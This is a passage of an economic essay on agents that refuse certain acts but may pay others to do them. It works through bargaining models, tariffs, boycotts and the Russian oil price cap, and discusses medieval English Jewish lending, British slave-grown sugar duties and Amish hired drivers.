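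The firm also prefers less scrupulous staff when customers do not understand the risks, but in this case because those customers do not know to pay for protection that would benefit them. British banks sold many people loan insurance they did not need, and buyers who could not see the problem had no reason to pay extra for an honest salesman.

Scruples may earn no premium if customers don't see the risk of dealing with someone who lacks them, or if they see it and would accept it for a lower fee. The surgeon's rule avoids both problems, since patients understand the danger and would not risk being murdered in return for a discount. A rule against lying may often be similar, because a customer can't agree to a risk that someone has hidden.

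### Hiring someone else to lie or cheat

An agent finds it harder to stay trusted if it is known to hire others to do what it will not do itself. Andrew's horror of murder would do little to reassure patients if he employed an assistant who did not share it.

Such a rule might give little protection. In the running example, suppose the forbidden act is cheating a business partner. An agent with no prohibition would gain 14 by cheating at a cost of 16. A constrained agent would still gain 10 by hiring someone else to cheat for 20. The rule reduces the gain from cheating by less than a third, so the partner has almost as much to fear from the constrained agent as from the unconstrained one.

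No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people continue to trust an agent that hires liars or cheats. The closest historical evidence comes from Pennsylvania during the Seven Years' War, where a dispute broke out over who should pay for the colony's defence when Quakers were pacifists, though the complaint was not that they had hired others to fight. According to Sahle, critics accused Quaker politicians of using pacifism as a cover for greed, and pamphlets in London attacked Quaker businessmen as war profiteers. The movement responded by expelling many more members for business offences. The episode suggests that people may stop admiring a scruple if they think others bear the burden of it.

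An agent that never lies has an unusual way to preserve trust, because a partner can ask it directly whether it has hired anyone to deceive them, and it must answer truthfully or refuse to answer. If it also never breaks a promise, the partner can ask it to promise not to hire liars or cheats during their dealings. This works only if the partner knows what to ask and the agent cannot avoid the question by staying ignorant of what its contractors do.

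An agent can keep its partners' trust much more easily when the act it buys does not threaten them. Someone who never lies but buys meat will not lose the confidence of customers who eat meat themselves. If partners do fear the act, the agent may also have to refuse to hire others to do it. At a price of 20, the agent would then lose the 10 it gains from each purchase, and the seller would lose its own gain of 10. If the seller found no other customer, its wealth would stay at 100, and anything the buyer earned from trust would raise the buyer's share above 90%.

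## How buyers can lower the price or limit the seller's growth

A constrained buyer that keeps buying can still try to pay less, buy less, or leave the seller with less to reinvest. Most of these measures require the buyer to give something up, so it has to decide how much it would sacrifice to slow a rival's growth.

### Counting a rival's gain as a loss

Suppose the buyer counts each unit that the seller gains as a loss of κ units to itself (κ is the Greek letter kappa). It should then buy only if its own gain exceeds κ times the seller's:

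30 − P > κ(P − 10)

The highest price it will accept is therefore (30 + 10κ)/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, it refuses any price above 20.

| κ | Highest price the buyer accepts | Price halfway between that limit and the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 9 | 12 | 11 |

A buyer with κ = 1 cares only about its lead over the seller. A buyer with κ = 9 cares only about its share of the total, because it starts with nine times the seller's wealth.

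The last column gives the price under Nash's theory if the seller knows κ. A buyer that minds a rival's gain pays a lower price because it has less to lose by walking away. Buyers therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they mind, which gives sellers a reason to doubt them.

Governments seem to be much less hostile than this on average. In *A World Trading System For Whom?*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2026) used tariffs around the world to infer how much countries care about their trading partners. They found that, on average, countries value a transfer to foreigners 25% less than a transfer to their own residents. This corresponds to a κ of −0.75, meaning a foreigner's gain counts as a benefit. But the average includes friendly countries, so κ for a dangerous rival could be much higher.

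The buyer should count only the gain the seller would lose if the buyer refused. Suppose the seller has time for only one job and another customer would pay 18. Refusing to pay 20 costs the seller 2 instead of 10, so the buyer should go ahead unless κ is above 5.

### Refusing to buy

The higher the price, the less a buyer loses by refusing to trade, and the more a seller with no other customer loses. At a price of 20, each loses 10, while at a price of 28, the buyer loses only 2 and the seller loses 18.

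England's Navigation Act of 1651 was a refusal of this kind. It required imports to arrive in English ships or in ships of the country that had produced the goods, which shut out Dutch carriers. *Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2024) cites Adam Smith, who accepted that the law was bad for England's foreign commerce but called it "the wisest of all the commercial regulations of England" because the Dutch navy was the only one that could threaten the country.

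The usual problem with a boycott is leakage: when one buyer leaves the market, the price falls and other buyers buy more. Suppose sellers perform 100 acts a year at a price of 20, and a buyer of 10 acts leaves. For each unit the price falls, other buyers want 3 more acts and sellers offer 2 fewer. The price settles at 18, where other buyers take 6 more acts and sellers perform 4 fewer. The boycott prevents 4 acts instead of 10, a leakage of 60%.

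The sellers still lose 196 in profit, because the lower price applies to every act they sell. The boycotting buyer gives up 100 if each act was worth 30 to it, so a buyer that cares only about holding back the sellers should join this boycott if κ is above about 0.5. If the sellers could not reduce their output at all, the price would fall further and they would lose 333, but other buyers would take all 10 acts, so the boycott would not help a buyer that wants fewer acts.

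Most of the sellers' loss goes to the other buyers, who gain 186. Snidal's argument about many competitors applies here, because the boycotting buyer falls behind everyone who kept buying.

### Buying less and taxing the purchase

A large buyer can often gain by buying less, even if it doesn't mind the seller's profit. Suppose many people on the buyer's side each want an act worth 30. Sellers will perform 10 acts a year at a price of 20, and one more for each unit the price rises. If the buyers compete, they bid the price up to 30 and buy 20 acts. They gain nothing, and the sellers gain 200.

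If the buyers acted together, they would stop at 10 acts. Ten acts at 20 each cost 200, and eleven at 21 each cost 231. The eleventh act is priced at 21 but adds 31 to the total bill, which is more than the 30 it is worth.

A government can produce this result with a tax of 10 per act. The buyers still pay 30 per act, but the sellers receive only 20, and the government collects 100 in total. When the sellers are foreign, the tax is a tariff, and economists call the most profitable rate the optimal tariff. John Stuart Mill and Charles Bickerdike worked out the classic rule, which sets the rate at 1 divided by the elasticity of supply. This elasticity is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. At a price of 20, a 1% rise brings 2% more acts, so the elasticity is 2 and the optimal tariff is 50%.

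Rivalry with the seller raises the buyer's best tariff rate. Going slightly above the rate that maximizes the buyer's own gain barely reduces that gain, but it noticeably reduces the seller's. For example, cutting purchases from 10 acts to 9 lowers the buying side's gain from 100 to 99 and the sellers' gain from 50 to 40.5. In this example, the best rate under rivalry is (1 + κ) divided by the elasticity.

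| | Acts | Price paid to sellers | Tariff | Buying side's gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 20 | 30 | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| κ = 0 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| κ = 1 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 80% | 89 | 22 |
| κ = 9 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 154% | 33 | 2 |

Raising the tariff from zero to 50% helps the buyer and hurts the rival, so the buyer has to choose between the two aims only at higher rates. *A theory of economic sanctions as terms-of-trade manipulation* makes the same point about small sanctions, which increase welfare in the country that imposes them.

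Becko, Grossman and Helpman (2025), in *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment*, study winning allies as another reason for higher tariffs. In their model, a large country exempts its allies' exports from tariffs and taxes everyone else's. A higher tariff lowers the price non-allies receive, so more of them become allies. The large country gives up a profitable tariff on each new ally, so it offers the exemption only if it values allies enough to make up for the loss. Whenever it does, its best tariff on non-allies is above the classic rate.

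The tariff increase is larger when the country values allies more and when more small countries are close to joining. Becko and co-authors estimated the effect using United Nations votes and military spending. If the United States were the only great power, caring about allies would more than double its tariff. When two great powers compete for allies, this concern raises tariffs by about 31%. A constrained buyer could copy the method by exempting sellers that support it on other matters.

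A tax also works when one buyer bargains with one seller. If the buyer owes its government 16 on the purchase, it can pay the seller at most 14, and the halfway price falls from 20 to 12, which is the share-neutral price. The buyer keeps 2 and the government collects 16. But the tax prevents any purchase worth less than 26 to the buyer, even though the seller could do the work for 10. It also fails if the government refunds the money to the buyer, because the buyer can then pay the seller more.

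### Retaliation and the remaining room for deals

Sellers and their governments can respond with taxes of their own. Mattoo and co-authors model two rival countries, each of which cares about its own welfare plus ρ times its lead over the other. This is the κ rule with κ = ρ/(1 + ρ), so κ stays below 1 unless a country cares only about its lead. When the countries don't cooperate, rivalry raises at least one country's tariff, and it raises both if each country responds to a higher tariff by raising its own.

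Rivals can still gain from cooperation. Unless they care only about the lead, the set of efficient tariff agreements is the same as before the rivalry began, because eliminating waste would still produce gains that both sides could share.

Similarly, in the running example, if the buyer and seller each have a κ of 0.5, the buyer accepts any price below 23.3 and the seller accepts any price above 16.7. If both have a κ of 1, the only price left is 20, and neither side benefits from the deal. More generally, some price satisfies both sides if the product of their κ values is less than 1.

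Reaching a new agreement may be harder because rivalry changes what each side could get without one. *Trade Cooperation in an Age of Geopolitics* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) describes two paths. The countries can let the old agreement collapse, fight a trade war and then negotiate a new agreement. Or they can skip the war, but then the country whose rivalry has grown less has to accept worse terms than it has now. World Trade Organization rules make this second path difficult because they call for reciprocal concessions.

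A deal between rivals can also harm other countries. In 2020 China promised to buy set quantities of American goods, and World Bank researchers predicted losses for exporters in Europe and Latin America if China bought less from them. Mattoo and colleagues propose letting rivals make special deals only if the prices they trade at with other countries don't change, though they admit this would be technically complex.

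### Containing a rival

A buyer might also limit the seller's other business. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that sell each other inputs and compete to sell finished products to other countries. Each power can demand concessions from a third country by threatening to cut it off, but the threat is weak if that country can easily switch to the rival's product.

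When the two powers' products are close substitutes, each tries to contain the other by restricting the inputs it sells to its rival and pressing third countries to buy less from the rival. The rival's industry becomes less efficient as it shrinks, which makes its products a worse alternative, but the containing power gives up profitable input sales. When the products serve different purposes, the powers accommodate each other and concentrate on profit. Third countries can do better under containment because the two powers' demands partly cancel out.

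A constrained buyer does not sell forbidden acts, so weakening the seller would not win it customers in that market. Limiting the seller's growth makes more sense if the two also compete in some ordinary business. If the buyer earns 3 a year by selling equipment to the seller, withholding the equipment is profitable when the buyer earns more than 3 a year from business the seller would otherwise have won.

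The seller may get the equipment from someone else. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) simulates a conflict between the United States and China. In the simulation, reshipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade restrictions, and American export controls become much more powerful when all the Western allies join in.

### Bargaining together and setting a ceiling

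Buyers who compete for a scarce seller raise its price. If two buyers each value an act at 30 and the seller has time to serve only one of them, they will bid up to nearly 30. If they agree to negotiate together and take turns, the price falls to 20. But the buyer who is waiting can gain by secretly offering 21.

Larger groups also have trouble agreeing on what to give up. All 27 European Union members must approve its sanctions on Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026), Greece secured an exemption that let its ships keep carrying Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic, while Portugal and France blocked a ban on Russian cod and pollock.

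A buyer can instead announce a price ceiling. If it could bind itself never to pay more than 12, a seller with no other customer would accept 12. But if the buyer has misjudged the seller's cost and it is 13, the seller will refuse and the buyer will lose a gain of up to 17. The ceiling also fails if the seller expects the buyer to give in. A law that punishes anyone who pays more can make a ceiling believable, but sellers can still look for customers outside the law's reach.

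### The price cap on Russian oil

The largest recent experiment with a price ceiling is the cap on Russian oil, which Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes (2025) describe in *The Dynamics of Evasion*. Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's funds for its invasion of Ukraine, but a complete ban on using Western services to ship Russian oil might have made the world price spike. From December 2022, they instead allowed these services only for oil sold at $60 a barrel or less. Oil shipped without them was exempt. The cap therefore relied on control of shipping services, and it could lower the price even for buyers who had not agreed to it.

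The European Union later lowered its cap to $44. Its automatic formula would have raised the cap to $58 in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026), but members agreed to freeze it at $44 for a year. The United States has not lowered its cap to match.

Russia's main export crude, Urals, sold for about $15 a barrel less than the international benchmark, Brent, for two years before the gap widened to more than $24 in November 2025, according to Financial Times calculations in online.ua's *Russia's oil export revenues fell to a record low in 2025*. Voloshin (2026), in *Holding its ground*, put the gap at around $25 in September 2026 and attributed the widening to sanctions and embargoes together. The price cap is only one of these measures, and part of the discount covers the cost of longer voyages to Asia.

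Russian oil can sell at a discount and still exceed the price cap. Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026) reports that Urals crude cost about $91 a barrel at Russia's western ports in October 2026 and about $64 in November, after world prices fell. Even the lower price was $20 above the European cap.

Russia got round the cap by assembling a "shadow fleet" of tankers that do not use Western services. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, reports that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, while tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 37%. China and India both bought more Russian fossil fuel than in any month since at least January 2022, which is consistent with the leakage argument. Some of the oil also returned to the countries that had imposed sanctions,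 which bought €1.6 billion of oil products in October from refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude.

A European Commission report of 24 November 2026 gives the most recent estimate of Russia's losses (Kyiv Independent, *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline*, 2026). The Commission estimates that without the cap, Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude, and $10–15 billion more from petroleum products since March. It also thinks the shadow fleet has probably cost Russia more than $10 billion. The Commission was judging a policy the EU helped design, and such estimates depend on guesses about what oil would have sold for without the cap.

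Russia's income rose despite the losses. War in the Middle East cut off supplies through the Strait of Hormuz, which left buyers with fewer alternatives. Russia earned $102 billion from crude exports in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $101 billion it earned in all of 2025.

*Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* estimates Russia's total losses since the invasion at $87–130 billion, but that figure covers the whole discount of Urals crude to Brent, not just the part caused by the cap. According to the paper, the discount would have narrowed anyway as the shock of the war faded, and sanctions on particular tankers worked better than the cap.

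Economists also disagree about whether a lower cap would hurt Russia more. Wickenden calculates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October. Cardoso and colleagues find that a tighter cap and stricter enforcement hurt Russia less as the shadow fleet grows. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they estimate that lowering the cap below $60 would benefit Russia unless other countries produced more oil, and that a cap below $34 would amount to a ban. A likely reason for this benefit is that a low cap keeps Russian oil off Western ships, which raises the world price and the shadow fleet's earnings.

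In the running example, a price ceiling of 12 works because the seller has nobody else to sell to. Russia had other customers and could afford to build its own way of reaching them.

### Developing a permitted substitute

A permitted substitute lowers the buyer's reservation price without anyone else's cooperation. The substitute would have to be worth 16 to the buyer to bring the price down to 12 if the two sides split the difference, or 18 under the outside-option principle.

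A buyer may gain from developing even a weaker substitute. A substitute worth 12 would save the buyer 6 or 2 per purchase, depending on the theory. If the buyer needs the act every year and the interest rate is 5%, the buyer could spend up to 120 or 40 on developing the substitute and break even. The buyer might never use the substitute, because buying the act at 14 or 18 would be at least as good. The investment could look like a waste to anyone who did not know what the seller would have charged without it.

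A substitute can also reduce leakage, in which the lower price caused by a boycott attracts other buyers. If those buyers can adopt the substitute, they have a reason to leave the market too. But if everyone can use it, each buyer would prefer someone else to pay for developing it. A group can solve this by sharing the cost. In Alekseev and Lin's simulation, support for domestic industry had five times as much effect on relative military strength as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic. This suggests that building one's own capacity can sometimes achieve more than restricting a rival, though a constrained agent can build capacity only by permitted means.

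### A rule against paying others

A constrained agent could extend its prohibition to paying others for the act. It would give up its gain from each purchase, but less scrupulous competitors could no longer profit directly from its principles. Such a rule is hard to write without loopholes.

If a rule forbids only direct payment for the act, sellers can add intermediaries or set up companies that sell the result without revealing how they got it. If two intermediaries each keep 2 and the seller still receives 20, the buyer pays 24 instead of 20, and the extra 4 goes to two more unconstrained agents.

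The European Union has had a similar problem with oil. It banned products made from Russian crude, but twelve shipments from refineries that process this crude reached European ports in October 2026, according to Wickenden. In July the EU had given itself the power to ban dealings with listed refineries in other countries, starting with one in Georgia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU freezes Russian oil price cap adjustment for a year*. Each such extension covers another stage of the supply chain and takes more information to enforce.

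A broad rule might forbid anything that could lead to the act. In a large economy, almost any payment has some chance of leading to it, so an agent that regards the act as infinitely bad can hardly do anything. If the agent instead regards the act as very but not infinitely bad, the prohibition is no longer absolute, and the agent will buy when the benefit is large enough.

Limiting the rule to consequences that the agent foresees would reward the agent for not asking questions and expose it to blackmail. Someone could threaten to perform the act if the agent did something harmless, such as opening a shop, and the act would then be a foreseeable consequence of opening the shop.

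The agent could also follow a rule against any action that lets unprincipled agents exploit it for having principles. This addresses the original worry directly, but it depends on what counts as exploitation. The agent might be able to judge that without a definition, as people do when they recognise a swindle. A much more intelligent opponent could probably find exploitative offers that seemed acceptable, though it could arguably fool agents without principles too.

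For prices, at least, the agent could follow a simple rule and never pay more than it would if it had no prohibition. In the running example, the limit would be 13 or 16, depending on the theory of bargaining. This would remove the premium while still allowing the purchase. But the agent would have to estimate the cost of doing something it has never done, and persuade the seller that it would refuse a higher price.

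## Historical cases of buying what one refuses to do

There are at least three groups, with enough figures available to compare with the models, that refused to do something themselves but paid outsiders to do it. Christians in medieval England borrowed from Jewish lenders at interest, although the Church forbade Christians to lend at interest. Britain freed the slaves in its colonies and later bought slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, do not drive but hire people who do. The questions for each case are what the buyers refused to do, who sold it to them, at what price, who kept the surplus, and how each side's numbers or wealth changed.

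### Lending at interest in medieval England

The medieval Church counted a loan as usury if the borrower had to repay more than the sum lent, and from 1179 it could excommunicate open usurers. Koyama (2010) explains in *The political economy of expulsion* that in most of Europe this law bound only Christians. A Christian who could not lend at interest could therefore still borrow at interest from a Jewish lender. People of every rank in East Anglia did so, and the lesser nobility depended on these loans most.

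The lenders had much less choice than the seller in the running example. Jews across Europe lost their place in trade during the twelfth century, and many turned to moneylending because other occupations were closed to them. By 1200 Christian financiers in England had stopped lending against bonds, and Jewish lenders did almost all of this business for the next fifty years. England had about 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of around 4 million.

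The law let the lenders charge up to 2 pence in the pound per week, or 43⅓% a year without compounding. Regular customers could get a lower rate or more time to repay. The king also limited how many lenders could settle in each town, which probably reduced competition.

Nobody knows what credit would have cost if Christians could have lent openly, so we can't say how much of the 43⅓% was a premium. Christians who broke the rule did not charge less. Adam de Stratton charged £10, or 150%, every two months on a loan of £6 13s. 4d., and Italian bankers charged Edward I between about 14% and 140% a year. But Christian lenders had to disguise their interest and found it harder to collect debts, so their rates are weak evidence of what credit would have cost in an open market. Koyama argues that Jewish lenders' rates stayed high because people needed credit whatever it cost and the Church's rule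 kept out most potential competitors.

Moneylending could be very profitable. Aaron of Lincoln left about £100,000 when he died in 1186, which made him the richest person in England after the king. A lender who collected the full legal rate and lent out all the proceeds would have doubled his money in about two years. Defaults, living costs and the Crown all slowed this growth.

In March 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts owed to them. The royal government responded in 1194 by making unrecorded loans illegal and storing a copy of each bond in an official chest. It gave the keys to two Christians and two Jews. Royal officers then helped the lenders collect. The registry made lending safer, but the king could also use it to learn almost exactly how much each lender could pay.

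The king's main tax on the lenders was the tallage, which a lord could demand from his dependants whenever he liked. In most years it was a modest part of royal revenue. A tallage in the 1230s was usually £3,000, with several years to pay. Henry III then demanded £13,333 in 1241 and another £40,000 in 1244, before the lenders had finished paying the first sum. The second demand came to £8 to £13 for every Jewish man, woman and child in the country, which a farm labourer around 1300 would have needed 480 to 800 days to earn. The Crown appears to have collected most of the £40,000.

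Much of the price Christian borrowers paid therefore ended up with a Christian king. In the running example, suppose the seller charges 30 and a king on the buyer's side takes 18 of the seller's gain of 20. The individual buyer gains nothing, but the buyer's side as a whole has 918 and the seller has 102, so the seller's share of the total is still 10%. The tallage worked much like a tax on the purchase, except that the lender had to collect it and borrowers resented the lender for it.

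The lenders could not threaten to leave, because Henry III would not let them. In 1254 Elias of London asked permission for the Jews to go abroad, and according to the chronicler Matthew Paris he offered to leave their houses and goods behind. The king refused. When Elias escaped with his own bonds, Henry prosecuted him for stealing royal property. Until 1280 the Crown also took everything a convert owned, so conversion was no better an escape. Rulers in parts of central and eastern Europe were still inviting Jews to settle on good terms, so Koyama argues that a right to leave would have limited what English kings could take.

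Without that ceiling, the king taxed the business until it failed. Lenders who needed immediate cash called in loans early and sold bonds at a discount to courtiers, who were much more ruthless about seizing a debtor's land. Monasteries and great lords gained estates from lesser landowners, who blamed the whole system. During the civil war of 1264–67, rebels massacred Jews in London, Worcester, Canterbury and elsewhere, and destroyed the chests of bonds.

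By the 1270s the tallages were raising disappointing sums. In 1275 Edward I agreed to outlaw Jewish lending in return for a tax on wool exports, though many Jews had no other way to earn a living and went on lending. On 18 July 1290 he ordered all of England's Jews to leave by 1 November. Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest any medieval English king received. The debts he took over from the Jews had a face value of only £20,000, and he never collected most of them.

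Koyama concludes that Edward expelled the Jews in exchange for the tax. Edward was known for breaking promises, and as long as Jews remained in England, Parliament could not be sure he wouldn't revive their lending and tax it again. Other historians emphasise growing hatred of Jews, the king's idea of his religious duty, or an illness in 1287 that may have made him more devout. Koyama accepts that these explanations may be partly right, but points out that a king who simply wanted the Jews gone would have let them leave earlier. This is better evidence about Henry III, who stopped them from leaving, than about Edward, who expelled them 36 years after Elias's request.

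England was not unusual. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how, on the king's orders, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306.

The case shows that a seller can charge a high price and still lose nearly everything if someone else has the power to take it. The lenders' lack of political power may not explain the loss on its own, since they also faced religious hatred and had few other occupations open to them. Italian bankers are a partial contrast. They were foreigners too, but they did not live in England permanently, they managed the king's customs revenue, and in 1289 he owed one firm £110,000. No records give the total amount of Jewish lending, so nobody can calculate what share of England's wealth the lenders held before the tallages of the 1240s.

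### Slave-grown sugar in Britain

Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in 1834 and ended the compulsory "apprenticeship" that replaced it in 1838. Many freed people left the plantations or worked less on them. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell, 2025) reports that the supply of sugar from the West Indian colonies fell by an average of 26% between 1838 and 1850. Cuba and Brazil could have filled the gap with sugar grown by slaves, but British duties kept it out of the British market.

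The duties below are for muscovado, or unrefined sugar, in shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds).

| Period | Sugar from British colonies | Slave-grown foreign sugar |
|---|---|---|
| May 1840 to February 1845 | 25 | 66 |
| March 1845 to July 1846 | 14 | 63 |
| From August 1846 | 14 | 21 |
| From 1854 | Same duty | Same duty |

A constrained agent might adopt a rule against paying others to do what it refuses to do. Britain at first had a similar rule for sugar, and it was expensive. The Spectator reported in May 1846 that, before duty, British colonial sugar had cost 33s. 8d. per hundredweight in 1844 and Brazilian sugar had cost 17s. Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to the 1846 Act, estimated that Britons had paid £24 million extra for sugar to discourage slavery abroad.

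The rule was also inconsistent. In a parliamentary debate in February 1845, recorded in Hansard, a speaker pointed out that Britain imported slave-grown coffee, tobacco and cotton without objection. British ports also handled large amounts of Cuban and Brazilian sugar bound for continental Europe. The high duty was also part of an older system that protected planters in British colonies from foreign competition, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal was moral.

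The Sugar Act of 1846 cut the duty on slave-grown sugar by two-thirds. Bentinck warned that it would encourage the slave trade. Some supporters replied that cheap sugar for the working class outweighed that harm, and others that continental Europe would eat the slave-grown sugar anyway. A third group, including the former prime minister Robert Peel, argued that free workers would drive slavery out of business if the two competed. According to Hansard, one opponent was astonished to hear the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, rejoice at the money he expected from taxing foreign sugar. The Commons passed the Act by 265 votes to 135. Revenue from sugar duties fell in the following years.

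Before the change, Britons ate almost no foreign sugar. Between 1846 and 1852, foreign sugar made up about 15% by value of the sugar they kept for their own use. In Absell's sample of ten suppliers, which includes sugar that Britain re-exported, Cuba accounted for 9% of imports by value and Brazil for 7%.

British buyers kept most of the benefit on each sale. Absell used monthly prices to estimate how a cut in the duty was divided. After 1846, foreign sellers raised their prices enough to keep only about 9% of it. Up to 91% went to the British side, though importers and shopkeepers may have kept some of that. Cuba, Brazil and the Philippines competed fiercely, so none of them could charge a large premium. Absell also suggests that planters who owned their workers could sell cheaply because they did not have to negotiate wages.

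As in the earlier discussion of entry, the sellers gained mainly by selling more. A British consul reported that sugar exports from Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil, rose from 40,000 to 61,000 tons soon after the Act, while the price rose by about a quarter. Together these increases would have raised the value of the exports by about 90%, although an unusually good harvest was partly responsible. The money went to planters and their financiers, not to the slaves who grew the sugar.

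Absell estimates that British consumers gained the equivalent of 31% to 43% of their spending on sugar, with more than half of the gain coming from trade with Cuba and Brazil. The net effect on the British economy was close to zero, between a loss of 0.15% of income and a gain of 0.05%. In Absell's preferred estimate, Britain's gains from trading with the West Indies shrank by 0.34% of income, which outweighed the increase in its gains from trading with India, Mauritius and foreign suppliers.

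Cheaper sugar meant lower wages for some of the people Britain had freed. In Antigua, pay for field work fell from 1s. 10d. a day to 6d., a cut of almost three-quarters. Workers in Barbados also accepted lower wages. Both islands had little spare land, so a worker who left the plantation had few other ways to make a living. In Guiana, Grenada and Tobago, where workers seem to have resisted wage cuts more successfully, planters had to bear more of the loss. This broadly fits bargaining theory, in which a party with a worse outside option gets a smaller share.

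The evidence on the slave trade is thinner. According to Absell, slave ships brought 994 more people a year to Bahia and Pernambuco in 1846–51 than in 1840–45. He gives the total difference as 12,780, but 994 a year for six years is about 6,000, so at least one figure must be wrong or refer to something else. In Cuba, a hurricane in 1846 damaged both sugar exports and slave imports, which hides any immediate effect of the Act. Both recovered in the 1850s.

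Absell thinks the Act most likely helped to maintain slavery in the Americas, and may have helped it expand, but he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of its effect on sugar production in Cuba or Brazil. If buyers in continental Europe would have taken all the sugar that went to Britain at only a slightly lower price, British demand made little difference to how many slaves the planters bought. The rise in Pernambuco's exports suggests that production did respond, but one province in a good year is too little evidence to show by how much.

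Peel's prediction that free labour would defeat slavery in open competition did not come true in the way he hoped. Cuba and Brazil continued to take market share from the British colonies until the 1870s. After that, subsidised European beet sugar undercut cane sugar from both free and slave plantations. Beet sugar was a permitted substitute for British buyers, although European governments subsidised it for reasons other than replacing slave-grown sugar.

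Sugar was too small a part of the British economy for us to learn much from this trade about the relative wealth of Britain and the slaveholding countries. The case is more useful as a warning that a calculation of shares leaves out people who had no part in the bargain. British consumers and Brazilian planters both gained, as the two parties do in the running example, while the enslaved people who grew the sugar suffered most.

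### Amish communities and their drivers

Most Amish churches forbid members to own or drive motor vehicles but allow them to ride in one. Members usually travel by horse and buggy instead, but one Amish stallholder said a horse can manage a round trip of only about 40 miles a day. For longer journeys, many Amish pay non-Amish neighbours to drive them. The drivers are often retirees or people between jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drivers make a living 'haulin' Amish' in rural Pa* (2019).

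One Pennsylvania driver told the newspaper that fares ranged from 80 cents to $1.30 a mile. The Penny Hoarder's *Live Near Amish Country* cites a local report that most drivers charged no more than $1 a mile, plus $7 to $12 an hour for waiting. These fares are several years old. The US government's mileage rate, a rough measure of what it costs to run a car, is 72.5 cents a mile from January 2026, according to ODP's *Notice of a Change to the Federal Reimbursement of Transportation Costs* (2026).

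The driver in Budgets Are Sexy's *I Used to Be an Amish Taxi Driver* charged $1 a mile, drove about 80,000 miles a year, took in $70,000 and, after costs, had a taxable income of $33,000, or about 41 cents a mile. If he averaged 40 miles an hour, he earned $16.50 for each hour of driving, and less counting the hours he spent waiting. This looks like ordinary pay for his time, with little or no rent. Amish America's *Amish Driver Help Wanted Ad* discusses a worse offer, a job that paid $90 a day to drive a vehicle the employer supplied, and judges the pay to be at or below the minimum wage.

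A family that drove its own van would pay for fuel and repairs but not for a driver, so the premium at these fares is roughly 41 cents a mile plus any charge for waiting. Five passengers who share the ride each pay about 8 cents of that per-mile premium. They also avoid the cost of owning a vehicle that would stand idle most of the week.

Fares stay low because almost anyone with a van can enter the business. Pennsylvania requires paid drivers to have a state certificate, which cost $350 a year according to Insurance Journal (2008). About 167 people had licences for driving the Amish in 2019, and another 29 had applied in the previous year. Many others drove without one and risked fines of up to $1,000. Licensed drivers had complained about the unlicensed ones, and the state had begun to pursue unlicensed drivers by late 2007. The licence still exists. The application in Pennsylvania Public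 Utility Commission (2026) limits it to passengers "whose personal convictions prevent them from owning or operating a motor vehicle".

Amish churches also restrict how much their members buy. Amish America's *Rules of the Road* describes a church handbook with five approved reasons for hiring a driver, including visiting and medical care. The plainest groups allow hiring a driver only in emergencies, according to Amish America's *Forty Years of Driving The Amish in Lancaster County*. The churches make these rules for religious reasons, but the rules also limit what outsiders earn.

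The sums are probably small. Pennsylvania had 497 Amish church districts in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026), or about 67,000 people if its districts were of average size for North America. If all 167 licensed drivers took in $70,000 each a year, fares would total about $175 per Amish person. Unlicensed drivers could make the true figure several times higher, but even then most of the money would cover vehicles, fuel and the drivers' time. This trade could therefore continue for a very long time without noticeably changing relative wealth.

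The Amish population is growing several times faster than the population around it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, about 10,245 (2.5%) more than a year earlier. Since 2017 their number has risen by 32%, or about 3.2% a year. The college says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but at the latest rate doubling would take 28.

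Births and retention can account for almost all of this. Amish families have five or more children on average, and 85% or more of them join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders join. Suppose every couple has five children, 85% of them stay, and a generation lasts 28 years. Each generation is then 5/2 × 0.85 = 2.125 times as large as the one before, which is growth of 2.7% a year. The table shows how the growth rate would change with different family sizes or retention rates.

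| Children per couple | Children who stay | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 85% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 85% | −0.6% |

The calculation assumes that everyone marries and every child survives, so it slightly overstates growth at these family sizes. By this calculation, trade directly explains little of the growth. If Amish couples had two children each, their population would shrink even if taxis were very cheap.

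Trade could still help indirectly, by making the rule easier to live with. Vans take Amish stallholders from Lancaster County to a market in Philadelphia every morning, and a young person who can reach such a job has one less reason to leave the church. No study seems to have measured how many would leave if they could not hire drivers. A comparison with the plainest groups, which hire drivers only in emergencies, might help answer this, but the national totals do not list those groups separately.

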